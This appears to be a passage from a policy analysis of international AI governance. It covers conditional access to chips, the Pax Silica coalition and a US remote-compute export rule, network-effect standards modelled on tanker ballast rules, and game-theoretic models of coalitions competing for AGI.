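|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | members, and states that would otherwise miss out, share the benefits of safe frontier AI | members regulate frontier AI at home and help to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules | the United States and its allies, mainly through their control of chips |
| Certification of jurisdictions | certified states can sell products that use AI and buy AI chips | their regulation meets the international standard | the international body certifies, and states restrict trade with the uncertified |
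| Benefit sharing | recipients get computing power, access to models or money | cooperation on safety, if the provider asks for it | the provider |

Certification comes closest to a climate club. A government that let its companies ignore the standard would hurt all of its exporters, including those that only used AI to design or make their products, so businesses would have a reason to press their government for better regulation. But customs officers would have to work out which imports had AI somewhere in their supply chain, which might soon be nearly all of them. Nordhaus avoided a similar problem by proposing the same tax rate for all imports.

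Benefit sharing requires less of outsiders and carries no penalty beyond losing the benefit. How well it works as an inducement depends on what the provider shares. A provider can stop a payment or close an account on a hosted model when a recipient breaks its promise, but it can't easily take back chips already in the recipient's data centre. Chips also help the recipient become independent. Atoms for Peace is both a model for benefit sharing and a warning about it, because civilian nuclear help can spread the means to make weapons. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

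All of these schemes need a way to tell whether a state has met its obligations. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, as warning that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe. Results can change with the wording of a prompt, and evaluators can't anticipate every way a model might do harm. An obligation to "build only safe AI" would therefore be nearly useless as a condition for access. Obligations to report large training runs, admit inspectors and protect models from theft would be much easier to check, though a state could meet all of them and still build something dangerous.

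Most proposals would require oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager's team suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, and other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so governments would have to lower the threshold from time to time. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. A state that joined to get access would therefore accept obligations that others could later tighten.

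### A coalition of middle powers

The proposals above mostly assume that the leading AI states run the scheme. A proposal from 2025 starts instead with the middle powers, which can't realistically win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. Many of them would otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would also have to keep control of its AI.

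The agreement is meant to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. It would pressure states to join a separate system for verifying that nobody is doing so. A joint AGI project could use the same means to bring in reluctant states, though the agreement is not a plan for such a project.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state outside the verification system pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would respond with targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would specify the response to each breach in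 advance, so that members acted together and no single member bore all the retaliation.

The designers expect the trade restrictions to become more powerful as the coalition grows, as those in the Montreal Protocol probably did. If one superpower joined, the other would face a coalition that included its main competitor, and might prefer to join too.

A small coalition would struggle to attract members by restricting access. Suppose the restrictions block AI trade between members and non-members in both directions, and a country's loss is proportional to the share of the world economy that it can't trade with. When the coalition has 20% of world output, a country that stays out loses access to that 20%, while one that joins loses access to nearly 80%. Joining becomes the better choice for trade only after the coalition passes half of world output. The United States and China together produce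 more than two-fifths, so a coalition without either would need countries that produce over four-fifths of the rest. It would be at an even greater disadvantage in AI services, because the strongest models come from those two countries.

Early members would therefore need a reason other than trade to join. The proposal relies on fear of human extinction and of permanent domination by whoever wins the race. The low threshold for taking effect helps somewhat, since no country has to bear the costs of the restrictions until the coalition has some weight, and governments can see how many others are willing to act before they provoke a superpower.

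One critic objected that the United States could pressure coalition members one at a time and make it attractive for each to leave early, and that China has its own methods. The proposal's designers conceded that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it. They suggested very heavy penalties for leaving and argued that governments would have to believe deeply in the danger, because more superficial motives would be easy to undermine.

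The penalties are the weaker part of this reply, because a government that expected American pressure would hesitate to sign a treaty that also punished it for giving in. Pooling the costs of retaliation helps if the great power targets only a few members. If one of ten members loses 10, the other nine can each pay it 1, so that every member loses 1. If all ten lose 10, pooling helps nobody. A great power might not need to break up the coalition, since keeping out one large country could leave the coalition short of the 20% it needs to take effect.

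As the reply suggests, members would be harder to bribe if they believed an American victory would end their independence, because better trade terms could hardly compensate for that. Yet few governments are likely to be this sure before the technology is close, and by then the same critic expects a superpower to accept enormous economic costs for a chance at decisive advantage. The designers agree that even complete isolation might not be enough at that stage.

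### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The US-led Pax Silica is the largest existing coalition for AI supply chains. It covers the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI depends on. Diplomats signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, but reports differ on how many countries signed at the start. VOA (2026), the American broadcaster, lists the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, adds Britain, citing the Yonhap news agency, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven.

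India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and many others followed in June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members after the June summit. He distinguishes these members from the 35 economies that signed a statement on AI opportunity at the summit. One criticism he reports is the absence of Canada and Mexico from the group.

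Pax Silica grew faster than most coalitions of states, but its members took on very few obligations. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the European Commission confirmed the founding declaration was a political statement with no legal force. The group also promoted membership as an opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, argued at the June summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reports.

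On 15 November 2026, ten members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it in full. The declaration uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with a footnote explaining that some participants call it artificial intelligence.

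Most of the declaration describes what the signatories believe. They hold that economic security is part of national security and that no country should depend too heavily on a few suppliers. They then agree on what needs protection:

- sensitive technologies, including goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage
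- critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms whose disruption or hostile control would do significant harm

The only specific step the signatories resolve to take is setting up working groups. They also affirm that protecting these technologies and this infrastructure is a shared endeavour, but they include no deadline, inspections or penalty for a member that does nothing. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out that the declaration also allocates no money or production capacity.

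None of its clauses concerns the safety of AI systems. The signatories don't promise to test models before release, report accidents or keep AI under human control. The closest passage refers to technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could threaten the signatories' security, which is about keeping technology from people who shouldn't have it. In its introduction to the text, the US State Department proposes five working groups. One, on security and resilience, could in principle address model safety. Another would cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

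The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration do not commit to supplying anything either, although they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Pax Silica therefore lacks both parts of a linkage: a benefit that members could lose, and a safety obligation they would have to meet to keep it.

Its members do get some smaller exclusive benefits. Helberg announced a scheme called Pax Pass, which would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises questions about how the United States would pay for and monitor them. These benefits might attract members to a group with no burdensome obligations, but a government would be unlikely to let inspectors into its AI laboratories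 in exchange for faster shipping.

Even so, the modest declaration proved harder to sign than the founding one. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign in the following week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk of losing control over their own regulation. Tao, citing Euronews, reports that France had already described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

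The Europeans' worry makes sense even though the text doesn't bind them. If a group first agrees that a technology is sensitive and only later decides what members must do about it, the strongest member will probably have the most say then. A club that planned to add safety obligations after states had joined could expect the same suspicion.

Meanwhile, the United States was discussing safety with China, the main country that Pax Silica leaves out. VOA reports that American and Chinese officials planned to use a summit in Shenzhen that same week to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. An emergency channel the two sides had discussed in September was not yet operating. These talks also kept safety separate from access, since they did not offer China chips or models in return for safer practices.

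### The chip rule of the same week

The United States showed in the same week how firmly it could restrict access when it wanted to. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule on 15 November to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they were not allowed to buy, and the rule took effect four days later (BIS, 2026).

American export controls had mainly covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't import them could still rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this requirement can also apply to chips the data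 centre installed long ago, if it starts serving such customers.

Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier must presume that the centre has a forbidden customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them.

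A safety club could reuse most of this system. It would only have to check whether the customer's country is certified, instead of whether the customer is headquartered in China. Rented computing power is also a good thing to withhold, because the supplier can cut it off at any time.

The limit would have to be lower, though. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A company that rented just under the limit and used 40% of this capacity could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. Its model would need oversight under Trager's proposal, but no supplier would have needed a licence.

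The rule also shows that membership of Pax Silica has little to do with access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five countries that now need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Thailand and Singapore. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day BIS announced the rule. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they report their purchases, so it is now easier to supply an American data centre in Singapore than a Singaporean one.

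Members had already had a similar experience in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including citizens of Pax Silica's member states, according to The National. A State Department representative told the newspaper that protecting critical technologies was compatible with the coalition's aims. That may be so, but a government will not accept demanding obligations in return for access that another government can end without warning. Making access conditional on safety obligations works only if the supplier's promise of access to those who comply is as credible as its threat to deny access to those who don't.

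The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier American policy, came closer to conditional access. It sorted countries into tiers and gave special status to approved data-centre operators. The government never enforced it, and the November rule repeals it.

The new rule may not last in its present form either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A court might decide that BIS still needs such a law.

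### Which states could linkage move?

How much a state would give up for access depends on what it could get elsewhere and what it could withhold in return.

| Position | Examples | Effect of losing access | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| depends on foreign chips and models | most countries | severe | turn to another supplier |
| supplies something the AI leaders need | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | serious | withhold its own supplies or build its own systems |
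| can build its own frontier AI | United States, China | limited, though China still wants foreign chips | build faster and retaliate |

States that depend on others for advanced AI would be the easiest to persuade to accept safety obligations. Few of them could build dangerous AI themselves, but their obligations might still matter, because a company that wanted to escape oversight could rent computing power there. If every country with large data centres required operators to report big training runs, such a company would have fewer places to avoid oversight.

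Dependent states can also deal with both sides. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, a Hong Kong editorial, notes that Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to the rival organisation that China founded in Shanghai. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister highlighted practical cooperation with China on AI. If both powers offer technology, a safety condition works only if both impose it, because a state that finds one supplier's condition too demanding can otherwise go to the other.

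The states in the middle row have more to bargain with. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, South Korea dominates advanced memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia. These states also lose money when they exclude others. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict ASML's sales to China. Buchner and colleagues found the same problem with research, but here the country calling for exclusion would leave much of the cost to an ally.

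Repeated restrictions also encourage these states to supply themselves. IO+ describes a coalition of eight European companies that plans to develop chip design centres, cloud services and AI infrastructure. It also describes a joint plan by ASML and the French AI developer Mistral for European computing capacity to train models. At the launch, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Europe is far from independent, but each year that such projects succeed, a threat to withhold AI will probably affect it less.

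China would be much harder to move. It already builds frontier models, and it can retaliate. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard, China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. It used this position in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in response to American chip restrictions (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*). China might accept safety obligations in return for better chips, which it clearly wants, but the November rule doesn't offer that exchange, because it applies the same restriction to Chinese companies however carefully they build AI.

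A club would struggle to enforce safety obligations on the United States, which controls much of what the club would withhold. Under Chips for Peace, the United States would promise to regulate its own developers, but the allies that depend on its technology could hardly cut it off if it broke that promise. Only the countries that supply its chips and chipmaking machines could try, and they would have to act together. If the Netherlands acted alone, it would risk American retaliation and damage one of its most valuable companies, while every other country would share any gain in safety.

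## Could shared technical standards bring in nearly everyone?

Tariffs and conditional access only work if members are willing to withhold something valuable. A technical standard can sometimes spread with less effort, because it becomes more useful to each country as others adopt it. Economists call this a network effect. Telephones are the usual example, since each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to call.

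In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argued that some treaties can spread by themselves in this way. When a treaty limits pollution, each country is tempted to let the others cut theirs. Requiring a technical standard instead may remove that temptation, because once enough countries have adopted the standard, the rest do better by following. One of his examples is the design of oil tankers.

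### Separate tanks for ballast water

After a tanker delivers its oil, it takes on water as ballast. Until the 1950s, crews pumped seawater into some of the empty cargo tanks, washed out others, and discharged the oily mixture before reaching port. The oil left in the tanks was about 0.4% of the cargo, but Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that the world's tankers discharged a million tonnes or more of it a year.

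Governments first tried to limit the discharges. The amended *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954) allowed a moving tanker to release at most 60 litres of oil per mile. Governments had to catch offenders at sea, and the country where the ship was registered held the power to prosecute under this limit. Countries with large fleets had little interest in strict rules, and the countries that cared most about their coasts could do little to impose them.

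The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) of 1973 and 1978 kept limits on discharges but also required owners to install certain equipment. Large tankers built from 1980 onwards needed separate ballast tanks, so that ballast water never touched the oil. Inspectors in any port could check for these tanks, and the port's government could detain a ship that lacked them. A country couldn't exempt its fleet by staying out of the treaty, because members' ports applied the same rules to outsiders' ships.

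According to Mitchell, the equipment cost owners $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling of the oil residues could save them $17,000 a voyage. Most shipping states objected, yet Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Both rules gave owners strong reasons to cheat and applied to the same countries over the same period, so he attributes the difference to how the rules worked.

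The ports' power to refuse ships also created the network effect, since separate tanks on one ship do nothing for the owner of another. A tanker is worth less if many ports turn it away, so owners have more reason to buy compliant ships as more ports enforce the rule. As the compliant fleet grows, a port loses less trade by refusing ships that don't comply. Virtually all oil tankers now meet the standard, according to *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015).

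The standard did not spread entirely by itself. Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which had much more power to influence others. The shipping states accepted separate tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The tanker case is therefore good evidence that an enforceable standard can bring in nearly everyone, but weaker evidence that it can do so without a powerful country to start it off.

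### When nobody adopts and when everybody does

A simple model shows why the start matters so much. Suppose there are ten countries. When m of them have adopted a standard, each adopter gets 2m − 8 and each non-adopter gets 0.

| Other countries that have adopted | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
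| 9 | 12 | 0 |

The first country to adopt would lose 6, so if nobody has adopted, nobody does. If everybody has adopted, a country that leaves would lose 12, so everybody stays. Both outcomes are stable, though the second is far better. The tipping point comes when a country gains by adopting, which happens once four others have adopted. In the earlier ten-country example, by contrast, a country could raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5 by leaving the full coalition.

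Negotiators need to persuade only four of the ten countries. If four adopt together, they break even at worst, and each of the other six then gains by following. Economists call a group like the first four a tipping set. Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther have applied the idea to environmental treaties, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite their 2012 work to support treating the Montreal Protocol as a tipping game.

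A treaty can also remove the risk of going first. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) proposes one in which countries first decide whether to join, then the members decide together whether to switch technology, and finally each outsider decides for itself. The members switch only if there are enough of them to make the outsiders switch too. In the ten-country model, a treaty that took effect once five countries had joined would never leave a member worse off than before.

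The result depends on whether, and by how much, another country's adoption benefits adopters more than outsiders. Suppose a country that stays outside gets a benefit of a from each adopter. It might free ride on their safety work or gain an advantage because they have accepted restrictions. If a is 1, adoption is worthwhile only after seven others have adopted, instead of four. If a is more than 4/3, a country would abandon the standard even if the other nine used it, so the free-rider problem returns.

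### Two rival standards

Network effects can also divide countries between incompatible standards. Suppose five of the ten countries have adopted one standard and five have adopted another, and each gets 2. If one country switched, it would be the sixth user of its new standard and would get 4, while the four countries it left would get 0 each. The next to switch would get 6, so the smaller group would quickly empty.

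The split therefore lasts only if switching costs more than 2 or if someone forbids it. The cost can easily be that high once a country has bought equipment and trained its engineers. If switching cost 3, no country would do it alone, but if five switched together, each would end up with 12 − 3 = 9 instead of 2. An agreement to switch together could be very valuable in that case, but it would not help if switching were banned.

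Making the two standards partly compatible eases the problem but preserves the split. If each country gets half the usual benefit from users of the other standard, its payoff in a five-five split rises from 2 to 7. The gain from switching standards falls from 2 to 1, so even a small switching cost keeps both standards in use.

### Can research create a tipping point?

Many useful technologies have no network effect. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether treaties would do better if they promoted new technologies instead of emission cuts. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) summarises his answer as generally no, except for technologies with increasing returns, which become more beneficial to adopt as they spread.

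Hoel and de Zeeuw are more optimistic because research can make a technology cheaper to adopt. In their model, each country that adopts gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country will adopt by itself if that costs it no more than 1. Suppose bringing the cost down to 1 takes 40 units of research spending. If ten countries paid 4 each, all would adopt and each would net 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. None could gain by withholding its 4, because the cost would then stay above 1 and nobody would adopt. For ten countries, this works as long as the research costs no more than 90, but an outcome where they all spend nothing is also stable.

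A coalition might do better still. Suppose spending only 6 on research would lower the adoption cost to 2. Eight countries could split the research cost and adopt, each gaining 8 − 2 − 0.75 = 5.25. If one left, the other seven would prefer to dissolve the coalition and return to the arrangement in which all ten pay. The leaver would then get only 5, so the coalition of eight is stable. If lowering the adoption cost to 1 were too expensive, that fallback wouldn't exist, and only four countries would cooperate, each gaining 0.5.

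Barrett makes a related case for what he calls strategic research, meant to turn a free-riding problem into a tipping game. He cites an estimate by Kavlak and colleagues that public and private research accounts for 59% of the fall in the cost of solar panels, against 22% for economies of scale and 7% for learning by doing. For AI, the equivalent might be research into safety measures that barely slow a system down. If the burden were small enough, developers would adopt the measures for their own benefit, and a treaty would have much less to enforce.

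### Do people choose the game they can win?

Treaty negotiators can often choose between a limit and a standard. A limit may achieve more if everyone complies, but a standard is easier to sustain. Barrett and Dannenberg tested which people prefer, using 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided into 60 groups of five. In 40 of these groups, the students voted four times on which of two games to play, and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote.

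In every round, each player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to free ride. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, each red card paid every player 2 tokens, and a black card earned its owner another 5. Each player got 10 tokens if everyone contributed and 5 if nobody did, but a lone free rider got 13. In the tipping game, a player who handed in a black card got 5 tokens whatever the others did, so free riders gained nothing from others' contributions.

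One set of 20 groups could choose a tipping game that also paid 10 if everyone contributed. Eleven groups chose it in the first vote, and the other nine switched to it in the second. For another 20 groups, contributing cost 2 more in the tipping game, so full contribution paid only 8. All 20 started with the prisoner's dilemma. Contributions in that game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the twentieth, yet only nine groups chose the tipping game in the last vote, and ten never tried it.

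This was probably a mistake. Every group that voted for the tipping game soon contributed fully, and players who voted against it earned more when the majority overruled them. The groups that did best in the dilemma were the slowest to leave it, since they still hoped to make it work. One student advised choosing the tipping game unless you trust the other players.

The tipping game was less reliable when players hadn't voted for it. The remaining 20 groups had to play each game for five rounds before the first of only two votes. Five groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never chose it afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that voting for the game had shown players that the others intended to contribute. A public commitment by several governments might do the same for a treaty.

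The students played for ten cents a token in groups of only five identical members, so the results may not carry over to governments. But the tanker negotiations followed a similar course. Governments tried to limit discharges directly for more than fifty years before they settled for a more expensive standard that they could enforce. A race to AGI may not leave fifty years to try a treaty that is better in theory but doesn't work in practice.

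### Which AI standards would spread?

The theory suggests two tests for an AI standard: whether it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and whether complying makes a developer's systems worse.

| Standard | More useful as others adopt it? | Cost to performance | Likely to spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and the software written for them | yes | little or none | yes |
| Interfaces between models and other software | yes | very little | yes |
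| Testing and certification | partly | depends on how strict it is | a common format might, strict requirements probably not |
| Hardware that can prove compliance | only if others refuse hardware without it | some | no, but buyers and suppliers could push it |
| Limits on training or speed of development | no | high | no |

Chips and their software have the clearest network effect. Programmers write for the chips that most people use, and more software makes those chips more attractive. Nvidia has benefited from this for years through CUDA, its chip-programming platform. Model interfaces also attract users, but they don't necessarily tie them to one supplier. Many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer can often switch to a competitor with few changes to its own software.

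A common test could spread because a developer would need only one report to sell in many countries. Scholefield and colleagues list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and propose that a network of such institutes oversee audits. But developers save the most when a test is both widely accepted and easy to pass. If each country recognised every other country's certificates, developers would go to the most lenient assessor. Restricting trade with uncertified countries, as proposed earlier, would add a penalty but wouldn't solve this problem unless the certifying body also checked the assessors.

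The closest equivalent of separate ballast tanks would be chips that could prove how their owners had used them. Such a chip might record enough about a large training run for an inspector to check it later. This feature would add cost and might expose secrets, and the owner would get little in return. But few companies make advanced chips. If they put the feature in every chip, or if large customers refused chips without it, developers would find it hard to avoid.

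The comparison with tankers fails for AI that a government builds and uses at home. A tanker has to enter other countries' ports to earn money, but a government can train a model in its own data centre and use it in its own army without another country's permission. If countries refused uncertified AI services, they would put pressure on companies that sell abroad, but much less on secret military programmes, which worry rival states most.

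Limits on training fail both tests. If nine countries slow down, the tenth gains more by racing ahead, so each new adopter makes it more tempting to stay outside. This is the case where a is large. Standards can support such limits by making breaches easier to see, but they can't make countries want to comply.

### Competing AI stacks

The United States and China are both trying to get other countries to build on their AI stacks, the combinations of chips, software, models and applications that work together. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American stacks. China's strengths include Huawei's chips and open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

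American companies are also recruiting governments directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* describes OpenAI for Countries. The programme was to begin with ten projects to build data centres and adapt OpenAI's products to local languages and needs. OpenAI and the governments would share the cost, and partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, which has a spending target of up to $500 billion in the United States by 2029. The programme's stated aims include a growing global network effect for "democratic AI".

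An early lead in such a contest can be self-reinforcing, which helps explain why both countries want foreign customers quickly. But the contest is unlikely to end with everyone on one stack. American export controls bar China from buying the best American chips, and neither government would want its armed forces to depend on the other's technology. Here the split lasts because switching is forbidden. Each new restriction also gives Chinese developers more reason to write software for Chinese chips, which makes the Chinese stack more attractive to others.

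Most other countries can use both. Open-weight models make this easier because a country can run them on its own machines, and the developer can't switch them off. That matters to governments that saw the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

### Using a standard without joining a project

Even a standard that everyone used would not amount to a joint AGI project. About 160 states had joined MARPOL's oil rules by 2021, but they don't jointly own a tanker fleet. A country that runs its public services on American models may have no vote on how the next one is trained, no share of the profits and no way to stop a dangerous training run. The Decoder similarly complains that OpenAI's plans for Europe leave the continent as a market and infrastructure provider for American-led AI.

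Widespread use might even make a joint project less likely. The owner of a dominant stack already has foreign customers, so it has less need to attract partners by sharing control. By the time those customers ask for a say, leaving may be expensive. Countries that want votes or guaranteed access would do better to bargain for them before they build their systems around one supplier.

Common technical standards could still make a project easier to run. If members already used the same tests and could verify what each other's chips had computed, checking each other would take less work. States could agree on these standards without agreeing on who should build AGI. Barrett recommended a similar division for climate policy in 2008, with separate but linked agreements for individual gases and sectors, each enforced in the way that suited it best. For AI, nearly every country might accept a common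 format for reporting accidents, and the few countries that make advanced chips could agree on verification hardware. Pooling the most powerful systems would still require a separate agreement that gave members reasons to stay.

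## What happens to a coalition if the first to succeed could take everything?

States that pooled their most powerful AI systems would need to stay together even if the first to build AGI could gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the others could no longer constrain or punish its holder. In the climate models, members are tempted to leave because outsiders benefit from the coalition's success. In a contest for a single prize, outsiders lose, so every state wants to be in the coalition. But each new member takes a share of the limited benefits, so the founders may want no more partners than they need to win.

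### Just large enough to win

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker studied contests in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. According to his size principle, players in these contests form coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win.

Suppose ten equally strong states compete for a prize worth 100. Each gets 10 if all ten share it, but if any group of six is sure to win, its members can take 16.7 each and leave the other four with nothing. The six prefer the full coalition only if excluding the four brings at least a 40% risk of losing everything, since a 60% chance of 16.7 is worth 10. More generally, a group of states gains by excluding the others if its risk of losing is smaller than the share of states it excludes.

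The best size therefore depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. Suppose the excluded states form a rival coalition, and a coalition of k states wins with probability kᵐ/(kᵐ + (10 − k)ᵐ). A higher m means that the stronger side wins more reliably. Each member can then expect:

| Members | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | Larger side always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
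| 7 | 10 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the states (m = 1), it gains nothing by excluding others. If strength matters more than that, the best coalition has six or seven members. Riker likewise expected coalitions to be larger than necessary when players were unsure how much strength they needed. An AGI club would be very unsure of this, so it might admit extra members as insurance.

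Riker also thought that coalitions of everyone fall apart because nobody is left to take anything from. His examples were the alliances that defeated Napoleon and those that won the two world wars. A universal AGI project could hold together if cooperation made the prize larger, for instance by preventing a catastrophe. But the same 40% threshold applies here. If excluding four states started a race with a 30% risk of catastrophe, six states that were sure to win would still expect 11.7 each, compared with 10 each in a universal project.

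When states differ in strength, the strongest may be the one left out. The sociologist William Gamson argued in 1961 that players want the weakest partners with whom they can still win, because weak partners claim smaller shares. Suppose three blocs have 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's AI capacity, any two can beat the third, and the winners divide the prize in proportion to their strength. The second bloc would get 58% of the prize by joining the weakest, but only 47% by joining the strongest. The weakest would get 42% with the second bloc and 38% with the strongest. These two would therefore choose each other and exclude the strongest. They wouldn't do this if the strongest bloc could win alone, or if the weakest feared the second bloc more than it valued the larger share.

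Even a coalition of the right size may not last. In the ten-state example, the four excluded states could offer two of the six 20 each and keep 15 each for themselves. The abandoned states could then make their own offer. However the ten divide the prize, some group of six could do better by leaving together, so no agreement is in the core. The bidding might stop once members had merged their data centres and could no longer change sides.

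### The fight after the victory

In the cases so far, the winners share the prize peacefully. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics modeled a different contest in *Olson vs. Coase* (2003), in which two of three contenders can join forces against the third, but then fight each other for the prize if they win. Esteban and Sákovics found that no two contenders would want to form such an alliance.

A simple contest shows why. Three states compete for a prize of 100, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of what all three spend, as if it were buying lottery tickets. If each spends what is best for itself, the results after subtracting spending are:

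| Arrangement | Each ally gets | Each state outside an alliance gets |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | – | 11.1 |
| Two allies fight each other if they win | 3 | 64 |
| Two allies split the prize but decide separately what to spend | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Two allies split the prize and set their spending together | 12.5 | 25 |
| All three share the prize without a contest | 33.3 | – |

If two allies expect to fight each other over a prize of 100 after defeating an outsider, victory is worth only 25 to each of them, because the second fight would use up half the prize. The outsider would keep the whole 100, so it spends four times as much as the two allies together and wins 80% of the time. Promising to split the prize solves only part of the problem, because each ally still hopes the other will do most of the spending.

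Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock call this the "alliance formation puzzle", because states often form alliances even though models like this one suggest that they shouldn't. In a 2009 paper, they showed that limited budgets can explain it. A state that can't afford to match its rivals alone may gain by pooling resources, even if it will have to fight its ally later. Suppose three states have equal numbers of chips and the side with more chips always wins. Alone, each state has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If two of them ally, they are sure to beat the third, and each then has an even chance against the other. This explanation fits AI fairly well, because chips are scarce and even rich states can't quickly buy as many as they want.

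For the same contest, Francis Bloch, Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Raphaël Soubeyran found in *When does universal peace prevail?* (2006) that a state gains by leaving the full coalition only if it expects no further departures, and that leaving is less attractive when the remaining states cooperate closely. With three states, each gets 33.3 in the full coalition. A state that left would get 44.4 if the other two stayed together but set their spending separately, 25 if they set it jointly, and 11.1 if they split up.

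In a coalition of ten states, one can gain by leaving even if the other nine stay closely united. It would get 25 instead of 10 if it could match the other nine's combined spending, but most states couldn't. A full coalition in an AI contest is therefore threatened less by one ordinary member leaving alone than by a strong group leaving together, or by the single state that could hope to win by itself.

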